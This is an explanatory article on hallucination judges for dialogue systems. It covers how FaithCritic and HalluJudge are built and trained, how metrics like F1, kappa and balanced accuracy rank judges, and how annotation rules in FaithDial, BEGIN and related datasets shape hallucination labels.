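# Trained hallucination judges for dialogue systems: building them, retraining them without released weights, and testing their verdicts

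## What a hallucination judge does and how it is scored

A hallucination judge is a model that reads a dialogue response beside its source text and labels the response as hallucinated or faithful. The language models behind chatbots write fluent text whether or not anything supports it, and a reader without the source often cannot tell the difference. People who have the source can, but they are slow and expensive. *HalluDial* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2024) instead used GPT-4 to label 91,785 responses from five models, then trained a smaller model, HalluJudge, on labels and examples from GPT-4. *FAITHDIAL* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) had trained a classifier, FaithCritic, on labels and corrections from human annotators. The measure of either judge is how often its labels match those a careful human reader would give. There are several ways to count these matches, and they can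 rank the same two judges differently.

### A source, a conversation and a response

These judges evaluate replies in knowledge-grounded dialogue. At each turn, the dialogue system receives a history (everything both sides have written so far) and a knowledge snippet, often a single sentence from Wikipedia, and must reply using the snippet.

The data for both judges comes, directly or indirectly, from *Wizard of Wikipedia*, a dataset by Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018). Each dialogue paired two crowd workers, an apprentice and a wizard. The apprentice chatted freely about a topic. The wizard saw paragraphs from Wikipedia and, before each reply, picked either one sentence to build on or an option marked "no sentence used". The dataset contains 22,311 dialogues and 201,999 turns on 1,365 topics, such as Gouda cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger. Wizards had instructions to be engaging and not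 to parrot the sentence, and the resulting conversations mixed facts with personal feelings.

In one of these conversations, the apprentice says they would love to learn to surf but are terrified of sharks, and asks whether the wizard surfs. The snippet defines surfing as a water sport in which the rider travels on the face of a moving wave, usually towards the shore. The wizard's reply begins "I absolutely love to surf" and goes on to call riding the forward face of a wave exhilarating. A chatbot will later play the wizard's part, and if it is trained on such replies it will invent hobbies. Dziri and colleagues therefore treat the wizard as a bot, even though the reply may well have been true of the person who typed it. Their annotators marked it as a partial hallucination because the snippet supports the mention of the wave's forward face but not the love of surfing. They rewrote the reply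 so that the bot admits it cannot surf and gives the definition.

Formally, a response is faithful to a body of knowledge if one or more facts in that body logically entail it, meaning that the response must be true if those facts are. The definition of surfing could be true even if the wizard hated the sea, so "I absolutely love to surf" is unfaithful. A single unsupported clause makes the whole response unfaithful. Taken literally, this standard also makes the annotators' own correction unfaithful, because nothing in the snippet establishes that the wizard is a bot.

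The dialogue history is not part of this condition, so a fact the user mentioned two turns ago does not count as support. Luo and colleagues do count such a fact, because they call a response hallucinated if it contradicts the snippet or if a reader cannot verify it from the snippet and the dialogue context.

A true statement is still a hallucination if the source doesn't support it. A reply adding that Hawaii is famous for its surf would be true, but hallucinated with respect to this snippet. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example, in which a document says the 2024 Summer Olympics were held on Mars and the user asks where the Games took place according to the document. If the model answers "Paris", it is hallucinating, even though the Games were held there. The answer "Mars" would be faithful to the document, though false.

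Checking a response for faithfulness is more practical than checking it for truth. A faithfulness check needs only the text the judge is given, while a truth check needs an outside authority on the facts, which Bang and colleagues note can be difficult to define and at times controversial. The drawback is that a judge of faithfulness treats any mistake in its source as correct.

### What the judge reads and returns

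A hallucination judge takes at least the snippet and the response as input and returns at least one label. FaithCritic does roughly this minimum. HalluJudge also takes the dialogue history as input, and it returns a yes or no, the words it judges to be hallucinated, and a reason.

Luo and colleagues show the format with an example about the internet. According to the snippet, a wider audience came online only in 1995, after restrictions on commercial traffic were lifted. In the response, public access begins in the early 1980s and is unrestricted from the start. The model verdict is "Yes", followed by a quotation of the unsupported claim and a sentence contrasting it with the 1995 date. The quotation gives a person something to check beyond a bare label.

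Other judges return a number, such as the probability that the response is hallucinated, and someone has to choose the threshold for flagging a response. A stricter threshold misses fewer hallucinations but flags more responses that contain none.

FaithCritic and HalluJudge are trained judges: their weights, the fitted numbers that make up a model, come from training on labelled examples of this very task. Three other kinds of tool do similar work:

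- A prompted judge is a general language model that gets the definition as an instruction, with no training for the task. The prompt in *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) has Claude check a response against the snippet and the history, tolerate conversational filler, and return a true-or-false field with a brief explanation.
- A general entailment model, trained to decide whether one text follows from another, takes the source as premise and the response as hypothesis. Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, tried one on dialogues where about half the responses were hallucinations that ChatGPT had written to order; it caught 78% of them, but only 60% of its flags were right.
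- A question-answering metric such as Q² turns the names and noun phrases in a response into questions, answers them from the snippet, and compares the answers. Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *Q²*, discard questions with "I" or "you" as the subject, as matters of opinion, which leaves the metric little to go on with a bot that loves to surf.

### What people do with the verdicts

A hallucination judge can be used to rank systems. Dziri and colleagues ran their critic on responses from two versions of the language model T5. It flagged 46.5% of responses from the version trained on *Wizard of Wikipedia* and 4.3% from the version trained on the corrected dialogues. Human raters, who read 200 responses from each version, ranked the two in the same order but put the rates at 55.8% and 23.2%, the second about five times the critic's figure.

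That kind of error can leave a ranking correct, but it makes a published hallucination rate wrong. With HalluJudge as the judge, Luo and colleagues reported rates from 2.77% of responses for GPT-4o to 13.38% for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat. The company Vectara keeps a public leaderboard of how often language models hallucinate when they summarise documents. Its scores come from the company's own detection model, HHEM, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025).

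A company can also put a judge between the model and the user to block individual responses. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells such a filter, and a sample configuration blocks any response that scores below 0.85 for grounding in the source. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the stricter of the filter's two settings lowers the score for anything the source does not state, "including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing". These make up a good part of almost every reply in dialogue. Errors also don't average out when the judge blocks individual responses, because each false alarm withholds a good answer from a user.

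### Counting the errors

Suppose a judge reads 1,000 responses that human annotators have labelled, 200 as hallucinated and 800 as faithful. The base rate, or share of responses that are hallucinated, is 20%.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators: hallucinated | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Annotators: faithful | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the annotators'. Here it is (150 + 720) / 1,000, or 87%. That is only 7 percentage points above the 80% scored by a judge that passes every response, which is right about all 800 faithful responses and wrong about all 200 hallucinated ones.

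Two other measures show this failure. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of hallucinated responses that a judge flags, here 150 of 200, or 75%. Specificity is the share of faithful responses that a judge passes, here 720 of 800, or 90%. The judge that passes everything has a specificity of 100% but a sensitivity of zero.

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which here is 150 of 230, or 65%. The judge wrongly flags only one faithful response in ten, but about a third of its flags are wrong because there are four times as many faithful responses as hallucinated ones.

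F1 combines precision and sensitivity into their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low. In terms of the table it is twice the correct flags, divided by twice the correct flags plus both kinds of error:

F1 = (2 × 150) / (2 × 150 + 80 + 50) = 0.70

This formula leaves out the 720 faithful responses that the judge correctly passed, so a judge can get a fairly high F1 without telling hallucinated responses from faithful ones. On a dataset that is half hallucinated, a judge that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.67. When Faujdar and Kadvani tested methods on summaries, a text-similarity score called BERTScore had the best F1 of any method they tried, 0.658, but did no better than chance. It flagged 99.1% of the hallucinated summaries, with a precision of 0.492.

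Macro F1 closes the loophole by also computing F1 with "faithful" as the target class, (2 × 720) / (2 × 720 + 80 + 50) = 0.92, and averaging the two scores, which gives 0.81. In *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, Opitz and Burst (2019) found a second formula in use under the same name, which averages precision and recall over the classes first and then combines the two averages. The two formulas can give results that differ by as much as 0.5, and they can rank classifiers differently. Luo and colleagues use the plain average of the class F1 scores. Their class scores for GPT-4o as a prompted judge, 72.66 and 85.01, average to the macro F1 they report, 78.84.

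Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance. If the judge flagged 23% of responses at random and the annotators 20%, they would agree on 0.23 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.80 = 66.2% of them. Actual agreement is 87%, which is 20.8 points above chance out of a possible 33.8, so kappa is 20.8 / 33.8 = 0.62. The judge that passes everything has a kappa of zero, because its actual agreement and chance agreement are both 80%.

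A better chatbot might hallucinate in only 4% of its responses, close to the rates HalluJudge found for several models. With the same sensitivity and specificity as before, the first judge would catch 30 hallucinations in 1,000 of these responses, miss 10, and raise 96 false alarms.

| Measure | Judge, 20% base rate | Passes everything, 20% base rate | Same judge as first column, 4% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
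| Accuracy | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Precision | 0.65 | undefined | 0.24 |
| Sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| F1, hallucinated class | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Macro F1 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Kappa | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The judge is the same, but its kappa has halved and about three in four of its flags are now wrong. Its accuracy has risen, but it is still below the 96% that passing every response would score at this base rate. Macro F1 scores from datasets with different base rates therefore can't be compared directly.

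Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, does not change with the base rate. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at Meta, argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that people should use this metric to choose judges. In one of their examples, with 1,000 responses and a base rate of 8.3%, judge A has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, while judge B has 0.57 and 0.92. Accuracy, F1 and macro F1 are all higher for B, but balanced accuracy is higher for A.

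They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the judge that best ranked a set of models 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro F1 and 61.7% for plain F1. The lead over macro F1 is modest, and the simulation drew the judges' error rates at random, so about half of them were worse than chance, which real candidates rarely are. The argument is also about comparing systems, whereas someone who blocks individual replies has to care about precision, which depends on the base rate.

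Collot and colleagues reject kappa, arguing that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the right answers are known. But in dialogue the right answers are labels from human annotators, who can disagree. Kappa at least measures the judge's agreement with those labels on the same scale as the annotators' agreement with each other. The three annotators for Honovich and colleagues reached 0.853 on a sample of 100 responses, measured with a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

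Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, used as a prompted judge, with models that only choose between fixed labels and return a probability for each. On 2,675 responses to question-answering, summarising and data-to-text tasks, gpt-6-sol and the label-only model pplx tied at a balanced accuracy of about 82.7%. But pplx missed 31.5% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the faithful responses, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. As a filter, pplx would therefore let through many more hallucinations, while gpt-6-sol would block many more good answers. Their macro F1 scores differ, at 84.6 for pplx and 78.9 for gpt-6-sol, but those scores depend on the share of responses that are hallucinated, 35% in this dataset,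 and don't show which kind of error either model makes.

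## Deciding what counts as a hallucination and labelling it

Accuracy, kappa and the other measures all treat the annotators' labels as correct. But those labels depend on the rules annotators are given, which differ between datasets. In *Wizard of Wikipedia*, the hallucination rate rises from about 20% to 62% if partly supported replies count as hallucinations.

Both figures come from *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022), which audited three dialogue datasets. It adapted its labels from BEGIN, a labelling scheme and test set introduced in *Evaluating Groundedness in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021). FaithDial's annotators then followed the audit's instructions. The labelling rules changed from one work to the next, although Nouha Dziri is the first author of all three.

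### Replies that are hard to label

Suppose a user says that people portray romance as grand, unattainable gestures, and the snippet describes love as a variety of emotional and mental states. The wizard agrees about the gestures, then restates the snippet. The snippet fully supports the second half of the reply but none of the first. The audit labels this a partial hallucination, but a judge with only two labels needs a rule for choosing between them, and FaithDial's rule is to label the reply "hallucinated".

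Opinions and feelings are a bigger group. BEGIN counts "I love to take walks in the park" as a hallucination, although Dziri and colleagues grant that such remarks may be acceptable between people. More than half of the hallucinations in each of the three audited datasets disclose something personal, so a scheme that accepted these remarks could report much lower hallucination rates. The audit still labels some personal remarks as faithful. In one such reply, the speaker says "I'm not sure" where dragons come from and then restates the snippet. This probably passed because admitting ignorance makes no claim about dragons.

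A response also fails if it adds a true fact that the snippet leaves out, such as one wizard's correct suggestion that *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban* involves time travel. Inference makes this rule harder to apply. FaithDial's definition requires logical entailment, but when Dziri and colleagues studied 150 of its responses, they listed common-sense inference among the ways the wizard used a snippet. One of their examples is the inference from "She finished some of her work" to "She did not finish all of her work". This isn't logical entailment, because someone who finished all of her work also finished some of it. Most people would accept the inference in conversation, but a strict judge would flag it.

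Annotation schemes also differ on content that only an earlier turn supports. If a user mentions being a vegetarian since 1983, the snippet lists motives for vegetarianism, and the reply opens with "Since 1983, that's a long time!", Luo and colleagues count the date as supported because the user stated it. FaithDial's instructions list "acknowledging information from the SEEKER" as a type of unsupported content, but its corrections don't follow this rule. The rewritten surfing reply says sorry that the user is terrified of sharks, which only the user's turn supports. The instructions themselves called for empathy when a user reports something very unfortunate.

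All three projects give generic replies their own label because neither "faithful" nor "hallucinated" suits them. Such replies make no claim that anyone could check. Examples are "That's nice" and, from BEGIN, "It seems you might like skiing in the winter", where the snippet defines a ski. If these replies counted as faithful, a chatbot could reach a hallucination rate of zero by saying "That's nice" to everything. Counting them as hallucinated would make the judge flag replies that contain nothing false.

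A reply can also be faithful but useless. In one example from the audit, a user who can't find a job and is thinking of retraining as a counsellor asks what the wizard does. The wizard answers that marketing is used to create a customer and keep them happy. The snippet supports this, so the reply is faithful, but the linguists marked it as uncooperative.

### Three versions of BEGIN

The name BEGIN now covers three sets of labels.

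| Version | Supported | Unsupported | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 2021 | Entailment | Hallucination, contradiction, off-topic | Generic |
| Final version, 2022 | Fully attributable | Not attributable | Generic |
| Audit and FaithDial, 2022 | Entailment, uncooperative | Full hallucination, partial hallucination | Generic |

The first version builds on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Dziri and colleagues split "neither" into hallucination (on-topic content that the snippet cannot verify), off-topic (content unrelated to the snippet) and generic (content too vague to verify). Contradictions made up only 0.6% of the development set (a tenth of the data), so a judge that looked only for them would find almost nothing.

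Annotators rated each sentence of a response on scales from 1 to 5, first for whether it was on topic and cooperative, then for whether it was objective and meant to inform, and finally for how well it was supported. Agreement was low, averaging 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Early disagreements also affected later ratings, because only annotators who thought a sentence was meant to inform went on to rate its support.

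They dropped the finer labels for the final version after annotators in a pilot struggled to tell them apart. Instead of a chain of questions, annotators answered one, choosing whether a response was generic, contained any unsupported information, or was fully supported by the document. Agreement (alpha) was 0.7. The responses had also changed, so the simpler question may not be the only reason for this level of agreement.

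The first version also gave "generic" and "off-topic" precedence over "hallucination" when the labels overlapped. According to the annotators' ratings, 78% of the generic responses and 71% of the off-topic ones may also contain hallucinated information. Hallucinations and contradictions make up 33% of the development set, or about 59% if the overlapping responses are included.

### The questions FaithDial's annotators answered

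FaithDial reverses this precedence. A reply can be generic only if the annotator has already looked for unsupported content and found none. The questions run as follows:

1. Does the reply contain information that the snippet does not support, such as facts, opinions or feelings?
2. If it does, what type of information is it, did a question or opinion from the user trigger it, and does the reply also contain supported content? The last answer separates partial hallucinations from full ones. The annotator then rewrites the reply as a relevant paraphrase of facts from the snippet.
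3. If it does not, does the reply express thoughts or feelings that the snippet supports, or facts that it supports? Two noes make the reply generic, and the annotator adds content from the snippet.
4. If the reply is faithful, does it cooperate with the user, for instance by answering the question? If not, the annotator rewrites it.

The order matters for replies like "That's what makes it such a interesting history to behold", a language model's comment on motor racing. BEGIN's first version labels it generic. An annotator following FaithDial's list could stop at the first question, because the snippet includes the date of an early race but nothing about whether the history is interesting.

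The effect may be large. In BEGIN's first development set, 27.5% of the responses, which came from GPT-2 and T5 models trained on *Wizard of Wikipedia*, were generic. When the audit's linguists labelled 200 responses from a GPT-2 model trained on the same dataset, they labelled only about 3.5% as generic and 81.2% as hallucinated. The models and samples differ, so the labelling rules can't explain the whole gap, but someone who compared the two hallucination rates without reading the rules would conclude the second model was far worse.

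### The audit of three datasets

Dziri and colleagues wanted to know whether dialogue models invent things because of their training data. They looked at *Wizard of Wikipedia* and two similar datasets: CMU-DoG, in which people discuss films using sections of Wikipedia articles, and TopicalChat, in which they use facts from Reddit, Wikipedia and news articles. Two linguistics students labelled 200 randomly chosen training responses from each dataset. Before starting, they discussed the task at length with the researchers and wrote out their reasons for 50 ratings.

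| | *Wizard of Wikipedia* | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hallucination | 19.7% | 61.4% | 46.8% |
| Partial hallucination | 42.3% | 5.1% | 17.1% |
| All hallucinations | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| Faithful and cooperative | 24.1% | 16.2% | 22.9% |
| Faithful but uncooperative | 8.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| Generic | 5.3% | 13.2% | 12.7% |
| Kappa between the linguists | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

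The three datasets have similar hallucination rates under the strict rule, but if only full hallucinations count, CMU-DoG's rate is three times that of *Wizard of Wikipedia*. People wrote these replies, and many of the statements in them may be true. The audit is therefore evidence that a chatbot trained on the data learns to ignore its source, but it is weak evidence of how often the crowd workers were wrong.

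In a second round, crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled 4,000 responses. These all came from *Wizard of Wikipedia* because its snippets are short, averaging 27 words compared with 215 for CMU-DoG and about 300 for TopicalChat. Candidates had to pass a 14-question test and a pilot, and four did. On 500 responses, each labelled by three workers, kappa was 0.75, compared with 0.89 for the linguists.

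The workers marked 74.4% of responses as hallucinated, compared with the linguists' 62%. Dziri and colleagues read this as confirmation on a larger scale, and both figures do show that most of the responses go beyond their snippets. But the gap is about 12 points, and with 200 responses in the smaller sample, chance would explain only about 7. The workers probably applied the label more readily than the linguists did, even with the same definitions. FaithDial's workers, who labelled a much larger part of the dataset, put the share at 71.4%.

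### How closely annotators agree

FaithDial's quality control was more elaborate than most. Dziri and colleagues had workers answer 20 qualifying questions and complete a pilot of about 60 tasks, then removed those who did poor work. A linguistics student checked around ten tasks per worker every day, rejected bad ones and blocked workers who repeatedly submitted them, while software detected copying from the snippet. The ten remaining workers edited 84.7% of the wizard's replies and earned about $17 to $18 an hour.

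Agreement between two rewrites of the same reply has no simple measure, so Dziri and colleagues had three new workers annotate 500 responses again and compared their labels. Kappa was 0.75 for the attribution classes (hallucination, entailment and so on) and 0.61 for speech acts such as asking a question or disclosing a feeling. The audit has the same two values, also for three workers and 500 responses, so these may not be independent measurements. The new workers' majority vote had an F1 of 90% against the existing attribution labels.

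Three more workers then judged 500 edited responses, and by majority vote 94.4% were faithful, up from 20.9% in the original dialogues. About one in eighteen responses in the corrected dataset therefore still contains something its snippet doesn't support, and a classifier trained on that dataset learns to accept such responses as faithful.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DiaHalu*, report higher agreement on a different task. They had ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each hold conversations with a copy of itself, kept 1,103 dialogues, and asked researchers in linguistics and language processing to look for five problems:

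- **Non-factual** content conflicts with real-world facts or includes things that don't exist.
- **Incoherence** covers speakers who contradict themselves or each other, and responses that don't fit the context.
- **Irrelevance** means leaving the topic or misunderstanding a question.
- **Overreliance** is a serious answer to something false or unanswerable.
- **Reasoning error** covers any mistake in the dialogues about mathematics.

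The annotators' kappa is 0.88. They first labelled about 50 dialogues in each of four domains, discussed their disagreements with outside experts and voted on them. They then labelled the rest, discussing and correcting labels where they disagreed. Chen and colleagues calculated kappa after all of this, so it may count some settled disagreements as agreement. People outside the group, working alone from the same instructions, would probably agree less.

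Lower kappas are common. *TofuEval* (2024) reports 0.42 and 0.34 on its two collections for the factual consistency of dialogue summaries, and *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) reports 0.591 for three annotators of real conversations with chatbots.

### What disagreement does to a judge's score

A judge can't agree perfectly with annotators who disagree with each other. In a simple model of this limit, half of the responses are hallucinated, and each annotator independently gives the right label with probability *a*. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². Chance agreement is one half, so their kappa is (2*a* − 1)². A judge that never makes a mistake agrees with one annotator with probability *a*, which gives a kappa of 2*a* − 1, the square root of the annotators' kappa.

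If the annotators' kappa is 0.75, a flawless judge scores about 93% accuracy against one annotator's labels. If kappa is 0.34, it scores about 79%. Using the majority vote of three annotators as the reference raises these ceilings to about 99% and 89%. FaithDial's kappa of 0.75 was calculated over several labels rather than two, so 93% is only a rough estimate of the ceiling on that dataset.

Annotators' mistakes aren't independent because annotators share habits. FaithDial's annotators, for example, tolerated expressions of sympathy about sharks. A judge trained on their labels can learn these habits and score higher against those labels than a flawless judge would. A small lead near the ceiling may therefore mean only that one judge imitates these annotators better.

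Some disagreements have no right answer. In one BEGIN example, the document describes a man only as "he", a director of paediatric neurosurgery, and the response is about someone called Oppenheimer who works in another field of medicine. The text doesn't show whether the response gives the right man the wrong specialty or is about a different man. The response is unsupported on both readings, so a two-label scheme removes the problem here. It doesn't remove it for "She did not finish all of her work", where the label can depend on the reading.

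Two judges that make no mistakes can still disagree if they follow different rules. Suppose one judge flags every reply with unsupported content, another flags only full hallucinations, and both apply their rules perfectly. On the linguists' sample from *Wizard of Wikipedia*, they would disagree on 42.3% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.26. On CMU-DoG, where partial hallucinations are rare, they would disagree on 5.1%, with a kappa of 0.89. A poor score on a new dataset can thus come from a difference in rules, and a good score doesn't establish that the rules match.

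FaithDial and DiaHalu differ more. A true fact that the snippet leaves out is a hallucination in FaithDial but is not "non-factual" in DiaHalu, which has no snippets. The marketing answer to the job seeker is faithful in FaithDial, but a DiaHalu annotator would probably call it incoherent because it doesn't fit the context. Retraining either judge on more of its own data wouldn't remove these differences.

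### What to write down before labelling

Teams often don't state how they define and label hallucinations. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination in generated text. Twenty-seven did not report agreement between annotators, and only six gave examples in their guidelines. Under one definition, any output with "one stuff that is not correct" received a 1, and "gibberish also gets this".

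Schmidtová and colleagues ask for every definition to fix the source that outputs are checked against, whether missing support is enough or only contradiction counts, and how finely to divide the errors. They also want researchers to publish low agreement, since it can reflect real ambiguity in the task. For a dialogue judge, the written rules should settle at least these points, each with an example:

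- Which texts count as support. It helps to separate the user's turns from the chatbot's own, because otherwise a fact that the chatbot invents in its second turn becomes support for repeating it in the fourth.
- Whether a reply fails when the source is silent, or only when the source contradicts it.
- Whether the label applies to a sentence, a reply or a whole dialogue, and what one unsupported clause does to it.
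- What to do with opinions, sympathy, admissions of ignorance and remarks about being a bot.
- Where generic replies go if the final judge has two labels, and whether annotators look for unsupported content before or after deciding that a reply is generic.
- Which inferences annotators may make from the source.
- How many people label each response and who settles disagreements. The team should calculate agreement from the labels people gave before they talked to each other.

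The team should keep the answers to the individual questions as well as the final label. Anyone can merge the partial and full hallucination labels later, but separating them again means rereading the dialogues.

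## Training a classifier on human-edited dialogues

FaithDial's annotators labelled the wizard replies they read and rewrote most of them. Dziri and colleagues used the labels and rewrites to build a training set of 34,000 replies, then trained a classifier on it. Both the training set and the classifier are called FaithCritic. They also trained the same kind of model on three other datasets, which gives some idea of how much the human labels helped.

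### The training examples

Each example has a snippet, a reply and a label. The 14,000 hallucinated examples are unedited replies that crowd workers wrote for *Wizard of Wikipedia*. The 20,000 faithful examples include both original replies that annotators found to be supported and replies that they rewrote. About 41% of the training set is hallucinated, compared with 71.4% of the original replies.

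FaithDial's training dialogues contain only about 18,400 wizard replies, so the 14,000 hallucinated ones must include partial hallucinations. A record in Dziri and colleagues' code repository for the project shows how small the difference between the classes can be. The snippet gives the dates and cities in which a concert tour began and ended. The original reply correctly puts the tour between September 2015 and March 2016, then asks whether the user can imagine "being on the road that long". The annotator marked this reply as part hallucination and part entailment. The rewrite gives the exact dates and the cities and drops the question. A classifier trained on this pair has to treat the original as hallucinated and the rewrite as faithful, although both have the dates right.

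Thousands of snippets appear twice, once with each kind of reply. This helps training because the classifier can't label both replies correctly by looking at the snippet alone.

Some of the labels are wrong. If the faithful examples have the same error rate as the corrected dialogues, about one in eighteen, then about 1,100 examples, or 3% of the training set, have the wrong label.

### How the classifier reaches a verdict

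Dziri and colleagues started from RoBERTa-large, a language model that reads a whole text at once instead of writing one word after another. It has about 355 million weights. The page for the released judge, McGill-NLP's *roberta-large-faithcritic*, shows the snippet and the response going in as a pair. (McGill-NLP is a language-processing research group at McGill University.) The verdict then takes three steps:

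1. A tokenizer splits both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and joins them into one sequence. It puts a start marker at the front and a separator between the snippet and the response.
2. RoBERTa represents each token as a list of numbers and updates these lists over 24 layers. In every layer, each token takes in information from all the others, so the model can compare a date in the response with a date in the snippet.
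3. A small network takes the final list for the start marker and computes two scores, *z*_H for "hallucinated" and *z*_F for "faithful". The higher score decides the label.

The scores also give a probability:

p(hallucinated) = exp(*z*_H) / (exp(*z*_H) + exp(*z*_F))

Training changes the weights to make the correct labels more probable. The paper doesn't name its loss, the quantity that training reduces, but the released model loads as a standard two-way classifier, and the usual loss for one is cross-entropy:

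L = −(1/*N*) Σ log p(*y*ᵢ | *k*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ)

Here *k* is the snippet, *r* the response, *y* the annotators' label and *N* the number of examples in a batch. Confident mistakes have the largest effect on the weights, because an example adds 0.11 to the sum if the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, but 0.69 at 0.5 and 2.30 at 0.1.

Dziri and colleagues published two sets of training settings, and they don't match.

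| Setting | Appendix of the paper | Command in the repository |
|---|---|---|
| Passes over the data | 10 | Not stated |
| Examples per batch | 32 | 16 |
| Highest learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Warm-up | First 6% of steps | First 8% of steps |
| Weight decay | Not stated | 0.1 |
| Number format | Not stated | 16-bit |

The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each step. With the appendix's settings, training takes about 10,600 steps, and the learning rate rises for about the first 640 and then falls linearly. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, which makes the model less likely to memorise examples. Neither difference is likely to matter much with 34,000 examples, but the settings file that McGill-NLP published beside the weights is the better guide for reproducing the released judge.

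The judge's input omits the conversation history, in line with FaithDial's definition of faithfulness. This keeps the input short, since the average snippet is about 27 tokens long and the average wizard reply about 20. It also prevents the judge from treating the user's statements as evidence.

But the meaning of a reply often depends on earlier turns. The snippet about the concert tour opens with "It began on September 9, 2015", and "it" can be identified as a Madonna tour only from the history. If a chatbot attributed the tour to another singer, FaithCritic couldn't detect the error. It could still flag the name because the snippet doesn't contain it, but then it should flag Madonna's name too. McGill-NLP's own example has the same problem. The snippet defines a cardigan as a knitted garment with an open front, and the response says that "the old version is the regular one", but nobody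 could tell what the old version is without the preceding turn.

### How much the human labels help

The other three training sets concern inference between texts. MNLI is a large general dataset for natural language inference, the task that BEGIN's first version builds on. DNLI and DECODE are dialogue datasets for training models to detect when a speaker contradicts an earlier statement. Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on each dataset and measured its accuracy on three test sets.

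| Training data | Tested on MNLI | Tested on BEGIN | Tested on FaithCritic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECODE | 62.5% | 58.8% | 38.5% |
| DNLI | 52.4% | 59.8% | 30.9% |
| MNLI | 93.1% | 61.1% | 81.6% |
| FaithCritic | 74.7% | 71.6% | 86.5% |

The classifier trained on MNLI gets 81.6% on FaithCritic without having seen any of its data. MNLI's labels record entailment, which is how Dziri and colleagues define faithfulness, so this result is less surprising than they suggest. Training on 34,000 labelled replies raises the score by 4.9 points, to 86.5%. On BEGIN, whose responses come from language models, it adds 10.5 points. In both cases, training on the dialogue labels removes about 27% of the MNLI classifier's errors, which is useful but less than the 86.5% might suggest.

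The paper's abstract gives a larger improvement on BEGIN, "12.8 F1", but this is the difference between two accuracies, 71.6 and 58.8. The lower score is that of DECODE, the weakest of the three alternatives on BEGIN.

Classifiers trained on DNLI and DECODE do worse than chance on FaithCritic, with the DNLI classifier reaching only 30.9% accuracy. Dziri and colleagues don't explain this result. Replies rarely contradict their snippets, so a contradiction detector should pass nearly all of them, which would make it right about 59% of the time if the test set has the same mix of labels as the training set. To score lower, these two classifiers must have learned a pattern that misleads them on FaithCritic. Although both datasets contain dialogue, they were unsuitable because they cover consistency between speakers rather than support by a source.

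The table gives only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the 28.4% error rate on BEGIN comes from missed hallucinations or false alarms. Some of the errors may come from BEGIN's generic replies, which fit neither of FaithCritic's classes.

### A possible shortcut in the data

Writing style may reveal the label in FaithCritic. This is an inference from how the dataset was built, and Dziri and colleagues don't report testing it. Annotators had to rewrite every hallucinated reply, so about ten people following the same instructions probably wrote roughly 14,000 of the 20,000 faithful examples. The hallucinated examples are unedited originals by other crowd workers, who had different instructions. A classifier that learned to recognise the ten annotators' writing could get many labels right without comparing the reply with the snippet.

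The annotation instructions created several patterns that the classifier could use to tell edited replies from originals. For example, annotators had to paraphrase the snippet and could not copy segments of it, whereas the original replies often contain long copied passages. Copying is normally a sign that a reply is faithful, but in this dataset it is also a sign that the reply is an original, and most originals are hallucinated. The supported originals should weaken this cue, though they are the minority of the faithful class.

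Annotators also turned the wizard into a bot that admits when it can't answer. A linguist who read 45 of the corrected dialogues found unanswerable questions in 48% of them. In these cases the wizard says it can't answer, then offers a fact from the snippet. Phrases like "I'm just your virtual bot" are therefore likely to be much more common among the faithful examples. Spelling could also help a classifier tell faithful examples from hallucinated ones, because the hallucinated originals kept their mistakes. The supported originals got light corrections for grammar and typos, according to FaithDial's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets.

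The classifier has learned something about support and can't be relying on style alone. FaithCritic does clearly better than chance on MNLI, most of which isn't dialogue, and beats the MNLI classifier on BEGIN, which contains no responses written by FaithDial's annotators. Some reliance on style could still inflate the 86.5%, and it would cause the most errors where a chatbot has learned to write like the annotators. This may partly explain why FaithCritic found so many fewer hallucinations than human raters did in the chatbot trained on the corrected dialogues, although it also found fewer in the one trained on the originals.

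Two tests would take little effort. One is to train a classifier on the responses without the snippets. Its accuracy should stay near 59%, and anything well above that would have to come from the wording. The other is to pair each rewritten reply with the snippet from a different dialogue. The new snippet would no longer support the reply, whose style is unchanged, so a sound judge should flag nearly all of them.

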